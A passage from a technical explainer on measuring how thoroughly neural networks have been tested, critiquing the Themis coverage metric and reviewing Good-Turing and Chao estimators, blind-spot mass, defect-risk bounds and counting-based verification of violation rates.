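Finally, the theory covers random noise, but three of the four kinds of noise in the evaluation are attacks designed to mislead the network. Phase 3 also selects noise for its large effect and adds the results to the earlier measurements. The fit then describes a mixture of random and selected noise, for which the theory gives no reason to expect a normal distribution.

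### Does a stable fit mean that the tests found the rare faults?

Even if every neuron's changes were exactly normally distributed, testers could identify the distribution without having seen everything in it. For example, a sample of 1,000 adults can be enough to estimate the distribution of heights accurately, even if nobody in it is taller than 2.2 metres.

Rare faults are the main concern. Huang and colleagues argue that most noise has a similar effect on a network, that only a tiny portion has an outlying effect, and that large changes are the ones likely to cause faults. If these claims are right, many of the faults are among the outliers, where a sample contains the fewest measurements.

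If one noisy input in 10,000 causes an extreme change, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such input, by the same calculation as for rare failing regions.

The fit would usually look just as good with the outlier as without it. An outlier that shifts the activation by 100 standard deviations moves the true average by only 0.01 standard deviations. The ordinary error in an average of 1,000 measurements is three times as large, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

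Themis generated 21,399 inputs on average in its evaluation. That many random inputs would miss a one-in-10,000 outlier 12% of the time and a one-in-a-million outlier 98% of the time. Gradient ascent should do better than random sampling because it searches for large changes, but it climbs towards a peak near its starting point and may miss a higher one elsewhere. Themis also stops searching for larger changes in a neuron once it counts that neuron as covered.

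Fitting each neuron separately also leaves out how neurons change together. A fault may require an unusual combination of activations that are each common on their own. Themis could estimate every neuron's distribution exactly without ever running an input that produces that combination.

The 95% figure for neurons also does not apply to faults. If each fit had a 95% chance of being correct, about 50 of the 1,000 sampled neurons would have an incorrect fit. Even a correct fit would not account for outliers that no test has triggered.

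### What the standard error measures

The MCSE measures the precision of the MCMC calculation, not how thoroughly the tests have explored the network. *How many iterations to run and how many digits to report* (Vehtari, 2020) explains that MCMC estimates vary from run to run because the method uses random numbers. The MCSE estimates the size of that variation. For a quantity with a standard deviation of 1, the MCSE is 0.1 after 100 independent draws and 0.01 after 10,000. Running four times as many iterations usually halves the MCSE without adding any data.

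The MCSE approaches zero as the number of draws grows, as the guide *mcse (se_mean)* points out, but it stays above zero for any finite number of draws if the quantity varies at all. The "0.0" in Themis may therefore be a small number rounded down. Themis takes the MCSE from the summary function of ArviZ, a statistical analysis package whose current version rounds to two decimal places by default.

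A simple case shows the consequences. Suppose a neuron's changes have a known standard deviation of 1, and MCMC estimates only their average, using independent draws:

| Noisy inputs tested | MCMC draws | MCSE | Rounded | Neuron covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.01 | no |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.00 | yes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.00 | yes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00 | yes |

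The neuron goes from uncovered in the first row to covered in the second with no new tests, only because the computer made more draws. A hundred inputs are also enough to cover it, although they would miss a one-in-10,000 outlier 99% of the time. Themis's actual model may be more complicated, but any MCSE shrinks in this way with more draws.

The score also depends on the scale of a network's activations. In the braking network, one could multiply both weights of h1 by 100 and have the final neuron multiply h1 by 0.01. The car would brake in exactly the same cases, but the changes in h1 and their MCSE would be 100 times as large. In the last row of the table, the MCSE would rise from 0.001 to 0.1, and h1 would no longer count as covered.

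As evidence that their fits are accurate, Huang and colleagues report that the average change they inferred for a network varied by less than 10% between sets of test inputs. This shows that the averages are repeatable, but not that the distribution is normal or that the tests included its rarest values. They also report that sampling 1,000 neurons and requiring an MCSE of zero reproduced the "ground-truth" coverage. That ground truth appears to be the same metric's score for all neurons, not the share of faults found.

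### The released version

The metric is available in MindSpore, Huawei's deep learning framework, but MindSpore's code decides differently whether a neuron is covered. It starts from the neuron's changes on a batch of inputs and proposes 1,000 random steps from there. The average change sets the size of the steps. The code always accepts a step towards more likely values and sometimes accepts one towards less likely values. It counts the neuron as covered if it accepts more than a set share of the steps, by default half.

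"Likely" here means likely under a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the neuron's own changes look like. The test therefore mostly measures the size of those changes, not whether they are normally distributed. Small steps hardly alter the likelihood, so the code accepts nearly all of them. For a batch of 32 pairs of clean and noisy inputs, a rough calculation suggests the code would accept over 90% of steps if the average change were 0.1, but only about 10% if it were 2. It would always count a neuron that never reacts to noise as covered.

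Huang and colleagues may have run different code for their experiments, since they describe an implementation in another framework, PyTorch. But developers who use the released version should not treat its percentage as the one defined in the paper.

### The evaluation

Huang and colleagues tested Themis on ten networks and six datasets: handwritten digits, two collections of everyday images, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps. They used four kinds of noise, each at five strengths: random normal noise, the PGD and CW attacks that Harel-Canada and colleagues had used, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error.

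They compared Themis with neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, surprise coverage and DeepImportance, which groups the activations of the most influential neurons into clusters and counts combinations of them. For each network, method and kind of noise, the procedure was:

1. Apply the noise at one strength and measure the network's error rate on the noisy inputs.
2. Run the testing method until its own coverage score reaches 100%, and count the faults it has found.
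3. Repeat for the other strengths, and calculate the correlation between error rates and numbers of faults.

Following Harel-Canada and colleagues, they called a correlation of about 0.7 or more strong. The results were:

| Noise | Themis | Four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.70 to 0.88 | −0.88 to 0.78 |
| FGSM | 0.74 to 0.86 | −0.63 to 0.77 |
| PGD | 0.71 to 0.86 | −0.89 to 0.76 |
| Normal | 0.70 to 0.95 | −0.68 to 0.79 |

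The paper's text gives the other methods' highest correlation as 0.59, but its own table has 11 of their 160 correlations above 0.7.

Huang and colleagues report that Themis found 3.78 times as many faults as the other methods. Themis generated more inputs than the other methods' average of about 17,300, but fewer than the 26,757 generated by surprise coverage, so running more tests explains only part of the difference. The search for large activation changes is probably a better explanation, since such changes often alter the output. But the experiment compares complete methods, so it doesn't show whether the coverage metric contributed anything beyond the search.

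It is also unclear how some of the other methods reached 100%. Huang and colleagues set k to 1,000 for k-multisection coverage. With the same setting, Usman and colleagues measured only 59.1% coverage on LeNet-5 from the 10,000 MNIST test images, and some sections may be impossible for any input to reach. The networks may not be comparable, however, since Huang and colleagues list 107,786 neurons in LeNet-5, while Pei and colleagues counted 268.

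According to the paper's summary, retraining on the faults Themis found raised accuracy by 0.21% to 8.77%, compared with 0.01% to 3.48% for faults from the other methods, although a later passage gives 11.56% for one network. Themis took 131 to 241 seconds per network. The paper gives this as 27.1% longer than the other methods in one place and 20% longer in another, but either increase is modest given how many more faults Themis found.

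### What the correlations show

Each of Themis's 40 correlations appears to be calculated from five pairs of numbers, one for each strength of noise. According to the University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r*, a correlation from five pairs must reach 0.878 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only four of the 40 do.

The 40 results are more convincing together than individually. Five pairs of values from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would give a correlation above 0.7 about 9% of the time, so 40 such results in a row are very unlikely to be luck. For the 160 correlations of the other methods, chance alone would produce about 15 above 0.7, close to the 11 in the table. The difference between Themis and the other methods is therefore probably real, even though each correlation is imprecise.

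But a tester can get a high correlation without measuring coverage. Suppose it always runs 10,000 random noisy inputs at each of the five noise strengths. If the noise changes the output for 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of them, the tester finds 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 faults. The error rate rises with these failures, so its correlation with the number of faults found is close to 1. A method gets a low correlation mainly if it runs fewer or less effective tests when the error rate is high.

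This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation of their result. They say that less accurate networks have more variable activation changes, so Themis needs more inputs before the fits settle, and more inputs expose more faults. That may be a sensible way to allocate testing effort, but it doesn't test the claim of full coverage, because neither the error rate nor the number of faults found gives the total. Checking the claim would require a network with a known number of fault-inducing inputs, such as the braking network, which has 833.

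The choice of noise limits the results too. Huang and colleagues motivate Themis with raindrops and fog, but their evaluation used neither. Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn that adversarial inputs are mostly unrealistic, and that a metric's response to them doesn't show that the metric can detect faults with natural inputs. The strongest FGSM and PGD settings allow each pixel to change by 0.5. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as is usual, that is enough to turn any image uniform grey, for which there may be no right answer.

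### Stated limitations and later work

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds testing time and that retraining on the faults doesn't guarantee that the network will stop making them. They also concede "a significant probability" that the changes settle into a normal distribution while the tests have missed a tiny portion of fault-inducing data flows. This makes the method's claim much weaker than full coverage, because a portion with a tiny probability can still contain most of the distinct faults, as in the earlier case of 100 common faults and 10,000 rare ones.

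No one seems to have published an independent replication of the results. In their 2025 review, Guo and colleagues classify Themis's metric as one that still requires settings from the tester, although Huang and colleagues present Themis as automatic. The tester has to choose at least the type of noise and its range of strengths, and these choices determine which faults Themis can find.

Later work could store the changes with their signs and fit distributions that allow heavy tails. It would still need to estimate the behaviour that no test has triggered, which statistical estimators for rare classes are designed to do.

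### Sensitivity as a sign of faults

Sensitivity can still be a useful clue to where a network fails, even if the coverage score is unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that greater sensitivity was associated with more faults, but their claim that a sensitive data flow inevitably changes the output is too strong. On test A, raising the braking network's speed from 0.8 to 1 changes the three activations by a total of 0.8, but the car brakes either way. At gap 0.9, raising the speed from 0.59 to 0.61 changes them by only 0.12 in total, but the car goes from not braking to braking. Whether the output changes depends on how close the input is to the boundary between two outputs, as well as on how much the activations change.

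A related method uses sensitivity to choose which unlabelled inputs people should label first. Huang and Bu report that when it selected 5% of the test inputs for LeNet-1, 81.8% of the selection exposed faults, a 20% increase over the best competing methods. An earlier paper on the method, *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023), reports that for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the share of selected inputs that exposed faults ranged from 30% to 55% depending on the layer where sensitivity was measured. The number of neurons mattered much less. The most sensitive 1% of neurons in a layer gave 52.9%, and all of them gave 55.1%.

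This way of choosing inputs works as long as sensitive inputs fail more often than others, so it can save labelling work even when nobody knows how many faults the network has.

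## Estimating what is unseen from what was seen once

Ecologists have a problem much like that of the tester with 100 faults. They classify the insects they catch in a rain forest, but they can't catch every insect, so some species never turn up in their samples. Over several decades, statisticians have worked out how to estimate what such a sample has missed. Böhme proposed in 2018 that software testers borrow these methods.

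In this comparison, the forest is the set of inputs the tester might run, each test is one insect, and each species is a class of tests that the tester defines. For an ordinary program, two inputs might belong to the same species if they take the same path through the code. For a network's failures, each species might be a cluster of similar failing images.

Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species in a sample contain almost all the information about the species missing from it. Common species provide little information because almost any sample would include them. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the species that appear exactly once (singletons) or exactly twice (doubletons).

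### The probability of something new

The missing mass is the combined probability of all species that have not yet appeared. It is also the probability that the next test shows a new species. The standard way to estimate it is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

missing mass ≈ f1 / n

where f1 is the number of singletons and n is the number of tests.

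This works because a test's species is absent from the other n − 1 tests only if it is a singleton, which is true for f1 of the n tests. The fraction f1/n is therefore the share of tests that showed a species found in none of the others.

The algebra gives the same result. A species with probability p appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all species and dividing by n gives the average value of f1/n:

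E[f1/n] = sum over species of p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The factor (1 − p)^(n−1) is the probability that n − 1 tests all miss the species, so the sum is the average missing mass after n − 1 tests. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, describe this identity as the source of the estimator's properties. On average, f1/n equals the missing mass after n − 1 tests, so it slightly overestimates the missing mass after n tests. The derivation assumes that the tests are independent and that each species keeps the same probability, but it assumes nothing about the number of species.

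Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths were singletons. The estimated missing mass was therefore 7 in a million, or one new path per 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths were singletons, and the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. No input had crashed the program. Böhme counted a crashing run as a different species from a normal one, so any crash would have been a new species, and the probability that the next input would cause a crash was at most the missing mass.

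### A lower bound on the number of species

A tester who wants to know what share of the species the tests have found needs the total number of species. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound for it in 1984. If the tests have shown S species, f1 of them once and f2 of them twice, the bound is approximately

total species ≥ S + f1² / (2 × f2)

The second term estimates f0, the number of species that the tests have missed. Suppose a rare species appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. The probabilities that it appears zero times, once and twice are close to

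e^(−λ), λ × e^(−λ) and λ² × e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring the probability of one appearance and dividing by twice the probability of two gives e^(−λ), the probability of none. If all the rare species are equally common, the same calculation with the expected values of f1 and f2 gives the expected value of f0. If some are rarer than others, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the expected value of f0 is higher than the calculation gives.

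The true number of missing species can be much higher than the formula's estimate. Suppose 100 species each appear once on average in a sample, and another 1,000 each appear 0.01 times on average. The sample will miss about 1,027 species. It will contain about 47 species seen once and 18 seen twice, from which the formula estimates 59 missing species.

Chao offered only a lower bound because the missing mass, however small, can always be divided among arbitrarily many species, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage*.

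### One set of failures, two answers

Suppose a tester has collected 1,000 failing inputs at random and sorted them into 40 kinds of failure. Twelve kinds appear once and six appear twice. The estimates are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure in total | 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) | at least 52 |
| Share of kinds found | 40 / 52 | at most 77% |
| Share of failing inputs that belong to unseen kinds | 12 / 1,000 | 1.2% |

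The tester may have missed nearly a quarter of the kinds, or more, but those kinds account for only 1.2% of failures. The two figures differ because all kinds count equally in the first, while the second, the missing mass, weights each kind by how often it occurs. If there are 12 unseen kinds, each causes one failure in 1,000 on average, so the tests could easily miss them.

The 1.2% is more reliable than the 77%. Suppose the 12 singletons came from a pool of 1,200 very rare kinds, each responsible for one failure in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 failures would contain about 12 of them, nearly all seen only once, so the tester would see much the same counts. The missing mass would still be about 1.2%, but there would be 1,228 kinds in total, and the tester would have found 3% of them.

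The missing mass has a sampling error too. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for its average squared error, which is approximately

(2 × f2/n + f1/n × (1 − f1/n)) / n

if one uses the observed counts in place of their averages. With the tester's counts, the typical error is about 0.5 percentage points. For any set of species, the average squared error is at most about 0.608/n, so 1,000 tests always give a typical error below 2.5 percentage points.

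The 1.2% is a share of failures, not of all inputs. If the network fails on 2% of inputs, unseen kinds of failure affect 0.024% of inputs, or about one in 4,200. This rate is probably more useful than the number of kinds for deciding whether to release the network. But it doesn't measure what share of the distinct faults the tests have found, which was the original question.

### How the estimates performed in fuzzing

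Böhme tested the estimators on six widely used programs, with ten 100-hour fuzzing runs for each. The true total number of paths was unknown for these programs, so the reference value was the estimate at 100 hours. Chao's estimate came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours for four of the programs, and took 48 hours for the other two. But the error was bound to shrink as the runs approached 100 hours, even if the final estimate was wrong.

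A longer experiment on libxml2, a program that reads structured text files, provides a better check. After 48 hours, the fuzzer had found an average of 6,672 paths, an estimated 67.3% of the total, which implies a total of about 9,900. Böhme kept the runs going for 800 hours, and they found 10,846 paths.

For the JPEG library, the estimates were wrong in both directions. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen exactly once and 70 exactly twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate, and the new estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was supposed to be a lower bound, but it was almost certainly too high.

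In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale, with week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. When they plotted the number of covered branches against the logarithm of time, the curve levelled off for only one program. For 22 programs it was a straight line, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same number of branches. Of the seven estimators they tested, the jackknife had the smallest errors. A simple version adds f1 to the number of species found, so it would give 52 kinds of failure in the earlier example, the same as Chao's formula. But when the true total was unknown, every estimator produced false peaks, which are predicted maximums that the fuzzers reached and then exceeded.

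### When the generator adapts

One likely reason for these errors is that most modern fuzzers keep each input that reaches new code and alter it to make more inputs. Suppose a program rejects every file that doesn't begin with a particular sequence of bytes. Random changes almost never produce that sequence, so at first the fuzzer is very unlikely to reach the code behind the check. Once one input gets through, the fuzzer makes thousands of similar ones, and it becomes much more likely to reach all the paths behind the check.

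This breaks the assumption that each species keeps the same probability. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias. For example, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the JPEG library's statements after ten minutes. A related formula predicted that this would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, analysed this bias mathematically and proposed two new classes of estimators to deal with it. Another suggestion is to wait until the fuzzer has little left to discover. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed signal of this, that the number of singletons has fallen to the number of doubletons. If all species are equally likely, Chao's formula then implies that the tests have missed half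 as many species as there are singletons. But the condition would also hold with 12 singletons and 12 doubletons if the singletons came from the pool of 1,200 very rare kinds, and the tests would then have missed nearly 1,200 kinds.

Attanayake and colleagues planned to test the signal by running the same fuzzer with and without feedback. If the feedback causes the errors and the signal works, both versions should give similar estimates once the signal appears. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out an experiment before the researchers run it, so it has no results.

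*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is also a registered report. To address the lack of known totals, the researchers proposed to generate 100 programs of about 100,000 lines each, built so that they would know in advance which parts are reachable. They would fuzz each program 100 times for at least 24 hours and check whether the true total fell within the estimators' 90% confidence intervals.

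Their second planned test uses real programs. *Reachable Coverage* counted all the inputs from a 15-minute period as one sample, so a branch was a singleton if the fuzzer reached it in only one such period. The choice of 15 minutes is arbitrary, so a reliable estimator should give about the same total with 5 or 60 minutes. It may not, because Kuznetsov and colleagues reported in 2024 that similar estimates became unreliable when they changed the sampling unit in mutation analysis, where testers plant faults in a program and count how many the tests can detect.

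### Choosing species for a neural network

Avoiding adaptive bias is easier than deciding what to count as a species. A tester can avoid the bias by drawing images at random from a fixed collection, because the draws don't depend on earlier results. The bias returns if the tester uses a generator that searches for new behaviour, such as DeepXplore or Themis, which uses gradient ascent.

If every data flow (list of activations) counts as its own species, 1,000 tests of a large network would give 1,000 singletons and no doubletons, because different photographs practically never share a data flow. The estimated missing mass would be 1,000/1,000, or 100%. Chao's formula for samples with no doubletons, S + f1 × (f1 − 1)/2, would give an estimated total of 500,500 data flows after 1,000 tests and about 2 million after 2,000. These figures would be the same for any large network, good or bad, because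 they depend only on the number of tests.

Coarser species give smaller answers. For the braking network, the tester could record only whether each first-layer neuron is on or off. With two decimal places, the 10,201 inputs divide as follows:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Failing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 5,150 | 0 |
| off | on | 2,600 | 0 |
| on | on | 2,450 | 833 |
| off | off | 1 | 0 |

The only input that leaves both neurons off is a speed of 0 with a gap of 0. A random sample of 1,000 inputs will miss it about 91% of the time, but will contain each of the other three species hundreds of times. When the sample misses it, there are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 0% and the estimated total is three species. The true values are 0.01% and four, so both estimates are close.

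But these estimates concern neuron patterns, not faults. All the failing inputs share a species with 1,617 inputs that the network handles correctly, so a tester can see the species without seeing the fault. If the tester also records whether the car brakes, the species splits in two, and one part contains exactly the 833 failing inputs. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which distinction will separate the failures this way.

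Failure clusters seem a better choice, but the clustering method can remove the singletons that the estimators need. For the house-number network, Aghababaeyan and colleagues kept 147 clusters and discarded 213 outliers. Without the outliers there are no singletons, so the estimators give zero unseen kinds of failure. If each outlier were its own kind, and no cluster had exactly two images, Chao's formula would give about 22,900 kinds in total. Neither estimate is credible, and they differ only because the outliers are treated differently.

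Coverage metrics cause a different problem, because one input reaches many cells at once. A single unusual image might reach a new section of the range of each of LeNet-5's 258 neurons. It would add 258 singletons, so f1/n could exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Here, f1/n estimates how many new cells the next input will reach on average. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this average from the probability of reaching any new cell, which is never larger than the average but may be much smaller.

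The estimate also depends on the sampling unit. If a driving network fails on an overturned lorry, the lorry may appear in 100 consecutive frames of a video. The failure looks common if the tester counts frames, but it is a singleton if the tester counts journeys. The journey is usually the better unit because the frames are not independent, but using it leaves the tester with a much smaller sample.

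### Blind-Spot Mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply these ideas to the data behind a machine learning system. Their species are the situations, or states, in which people use the system. They want to know how much of its use falls in states with too few examples. For a threshold τ, the blind-spot mass is

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than τ examples

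where P(x) is the probability of state x in use. With τ = 1, it is the missing mass.

One of their datasets, PAMAP2, contains movement recordings from wearable sensors. They used 1,533 five-second windows from two people and defined the states at three levels of detail:

1. With the activity alone, such as walking, there were 14 states.
2. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor, in six ranges, gave 44 states.
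3. Adding the intensity of the movement, in three ranges, gave 78 states.

The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement because the same windows were spread over more states. The recordings and people did not change, so the increase came entirely from how the states were defined.

Pal and colleagues' most striking result is a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5, which they found in two datasets. One is a set of 1,674 windows, separate from the data behind the 78 states and divided more finely. The other is 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, of which about 261 had a code that occurred fewer than five times. The 78 states could not have produced the 95% figure, because even with the maximum of four examples each, they would hold only 312 windows, or 20% of the total. Pal and colleagues take the agreement between the two datasets as evidence of a general property of machine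 learning systems. But each figure depends on the level of detail they chose, and with broad enough diagnosis codes the hospital figure would be close to zero.

They present the method as an application of Good-Turing estimation, but they calculated their results with a plug-in estimate, which takes the probability of each state to be its number of examples divided by n. A state with no examples then has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the blind-spot mass. At τ = 1, the result is 0% whatever the data.

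For the 1,000 failing inputs, the plug-in estimate for kinds seen fewer than two times is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, all from kinds seen once. The Good-Turing method estimates the mass of kinds seen k times as (k + 1) × f(k+1)/n, where f(k+1) is the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. For kinds seen fewer than two times, this gives 12/1,000 + 2 × 6/1,000, or 2.4%. The Good-Turing result at a threshold τ equals the plug-in result at τ + 1, so shifting Pal and colleagues' published curves one step along the threshold axis would turn them into Good-Turing estimates. The correction is small at τ = 5, since the plug-in figure is already 95%, but it matters for the states that testers have never seen.

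A large blind-spot mass also doesn't mean that a system fails often. Pal and colleagues write its accuracy as

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

This is true of any system, but it limits overall accuracy only if accuracy in blind states is limited. Networks often handle situations for which they have few or no examples. If B = 95%, a system that is right 99% of the time in supported states and 97% in blind ones has an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The method is better suited to deciding where to collect more data than to estimating how many faults remain.

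### An upper bound for users

The probability that a user meets an undiscovered defect is often more important than the number of defects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose to estimate it from reports by people who try a product before release. They treat each report as one test and each distinct defect as a species, which gives a bound of f1/n. Because the reports come from users rather than a fuzzer, each defect's weight reflects how many people would run into it.

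They justify the formula with an imaginary urn that contains some ordinary defects and a reservoir of infinitely many others, so rare that none appears twice. Any defect reported more than once must therefore be ordinary. Given the reports, the most likely size of the reservoir is f1/n. Some singletons will be ordinary defects that happened to appear only once, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that f1/n overstates the risk.

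It does so on average, but often not in a particular sample. They simulated a product with 20 defects, all equally common:

| Reports | Average bound | Average true risk | Samples in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 reports, the true risk was higher than the "upper bound" in 47% of samples. The bound exceeded the true risk by only 1.6 percentage points on average, because the expected value of f1/n is exactly the expected risk after 24 reports. Skorski's formula gives a typical error of about 15 percentage points for the estimate in this case.

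The bound's 89% success rate for 100 reports overstates its reliability. In about 89% of the samples, all 20 defects had appeared, so the true risk was zero and any bound would have held. In the others, at least one defect was missing, so the true risk was at least 5%, because each defect affects 5% of users. The bound would have reached 5% only with at least five singletons, but the average was 0.6, so it failed in almost all of these samples. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that one can add an allowance for sampling error. A release decision would need that allowance, and with 25 reports it would be large.

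They also argue that the method covers defects hidden behind other defects. If the sign-in screen crashes for 30% of users, those users can't reach any defect beyond it. The argument holds for the product as it stands, but developers usually repair the crash before release. If many people reported the crash, it isn't a singleton, so the bound could be 0%. But if the next screen also crashes for the same users, 30% of users would meet a new defect after the repair. Likewise, counts taken before a neural network is retrained no longer describe the new network.

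The simulations all used invented defects. Public bug archives don't provide suitable data, because people usually report a defect only once however many users it affects, so almost every defect in them is a singleton. Automatic crash reports avoid this problem, but a wrong answer from a neural network seldom causes a crash, so someone would have to notice the error before it could be reported.

### Singletons in small samples

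When a sample is small, one singleton more or less can change the estimate considerably. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model gives 15 answers to a question about which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers have six different meanings, which occur 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%, and one more singleton would raise it to 27%.

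They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when singletons make up more of the sample. Here it changes 20% to 20.4%, slightly closer to the true value of 21%. Vipulanandan and colleagues got this true value by assuming, rather than observing, that the model had another 21 possible meanings with a probability of 1% each. Under the same assumption, the estimate of the missing mass is almost right, but Chao's formula gives far too few unseen meanings, 2.25 instead of 21.

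In 360 experiments on simulated data and collections of text, the corrected estimates of missing mass were about as accurate overall as the ordinary Good-Turing estimate, and more stable when the sample was small and contained mostly singletons. With the settings used in those experiments, the correction is always small. It would change the 1.2% for the 1,000 failing inputs to about 1.25%. It also leaves an estimate of 0% unchanged, so it can't help a tester who has no singletons.

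### What no estimator can guarantee

A tester may need to know whether the missing mass is one in a million or two in a million, which requires an estimate with a small error relative to the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can guarantee this for every possible set of species, even with an unlimited supply of tests.

Their proof constructs different sets of species that can produce the same sample. Suppose the tests have shown one of two closely related rare species but not the other. In one set, the species seen has a quarter of the pair's combined probability, and in the other it has three quarters. Because the sample can be the same for both sets, any estimator must then give the same estimate for both. But the true missing mass, which also includes even rarer species, is 1.4 times as large in the first set as in the second. Mossel and Ohannessian repeat this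 construction at ever smaller probabilities, so after more testing resolves one pair, the same problem arises with the next.

Their theorem guarantees only that, at infinitely many sample sizes, the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%. But the Good-Turing estimator can do much worse on species of this type. Suppose the most common kind of failure accounts for half of all failures, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on. A sample of 1,000 failures will contain about 1.4 singletons on average, and so will a sample of a million. The tester may well see none and estimate the missing mass at zero, or see three and estimate it at about twice its true average.

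The estimator does become accurate in relative terms when probabilities fall off more slowly, because there are then many rare species and a large sample contains many singletons. Testers also have the most left to find in these cases. If a network has a long tail of rare failures, they can therefore get a good estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind, but the number of kinds in the tail remains unknown.

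## Making the total known: counting unsafe inputs and planting faults

A tester can get a known total by asking a narrower question. One way is to count every input in a defined region that breaks a written rule. Another is to plant a known number of faults and see how many the tests find.

### The violation rate

A formal verifier is a program that checks whether a network satisfies a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a rule that the network's output must obey there. It either finds an input that breaks the rule or proves that none exists. For the braking network, the region could be all speeds and gaps from 0 to 1, and the rule could be the driving instructor's rule to brake whenever the gap is less than twice the speed. The verifier might return speed 0.5 and gap 0.9 as a counterexample, but the tester would not learn whether it is the only one or one of 833.

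Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, turned this yes-or-no question into a counting problem. They define

violation rate = (inputs in the region that break the property) / (inputs in the region)

For the braking network with two decimal places, this rate is 833/10,201, or 8.2%. With three decimal places it is 83,333/1,002,001, or 8.3%. The number of failing inputs rises a hundredfold but the rate barely changes, because it measures how much of the region the failing wedge takes up.

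Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary verifier repeatedly:

1. Ask the verifier whether the region contains any input that breaks the property. If not, the region's violation rate is 0%.
2. Otherwise, ask whether it contains any input that satisfies the property. If not, the rate is 100%.
3. If it contains both, cut the region in half and apply steps 1 and 2 to each half.
4. When every piece has a rate of 0% or 100%, add up the sizes of the pieces at 100% and divide by the size of the whole region.

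Marzari and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so an ordinary verifier reports a violation and stops, just as it would if the network had only one violation. When inputs are limited to two decimal places, the counting algorithm finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, a rate of 87.7%.

The algorithm saves work by checking many inputs with one proof. In the braking network, 2,550 inputs have a speed above 0.5 and a gap of at most 0.5. For all of them, h1 is at least 2 × 0.51 − 0.5 = 0.52 and h2 is 0, so the car brakes, as the instructor wants. This proof covers a quarter of all inputs without running the network on any of them. The other three quarters contain both right and wrong decisions, so the algorithm has to divide them further, down to very small pieces along the slanted edges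 of the wedge.

The result is a real denominator, by which a tester can divide the number of failing inputs found.

### Why counting is hard

Finding even one violation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are each easy to check.

The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Take the formula "a or b or not c", where each letter is 1 (true) or 0 (false). The network

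y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

outputs 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Only a = 0, b = 0, c = 1 makes it false, so seven of the eight possible inputs give 1. For a longer formula that joins many such clauses with "and", the network has one unit of this kind per clause and adds up their outputs. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. If the tester declares that sum to be the violation, each violating input corresponds to one solution of the formula. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows one.

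This describes the worst case, but the exact algorithm is also slow on ordinary small networks. Marzari and colleagues ran it on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It took between 196 and 234 minutes with two inputs, and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

### Counting approximately

CountingProVe, their approximate method, counts exactly in only a small part of the region and scales up the result:

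1. Draw random inputs from the region and keep those that break the property.
2. Cut the region at the median of these violations along one input, so that each side contains about half of them.
3. Pick one side at random and discard the other.
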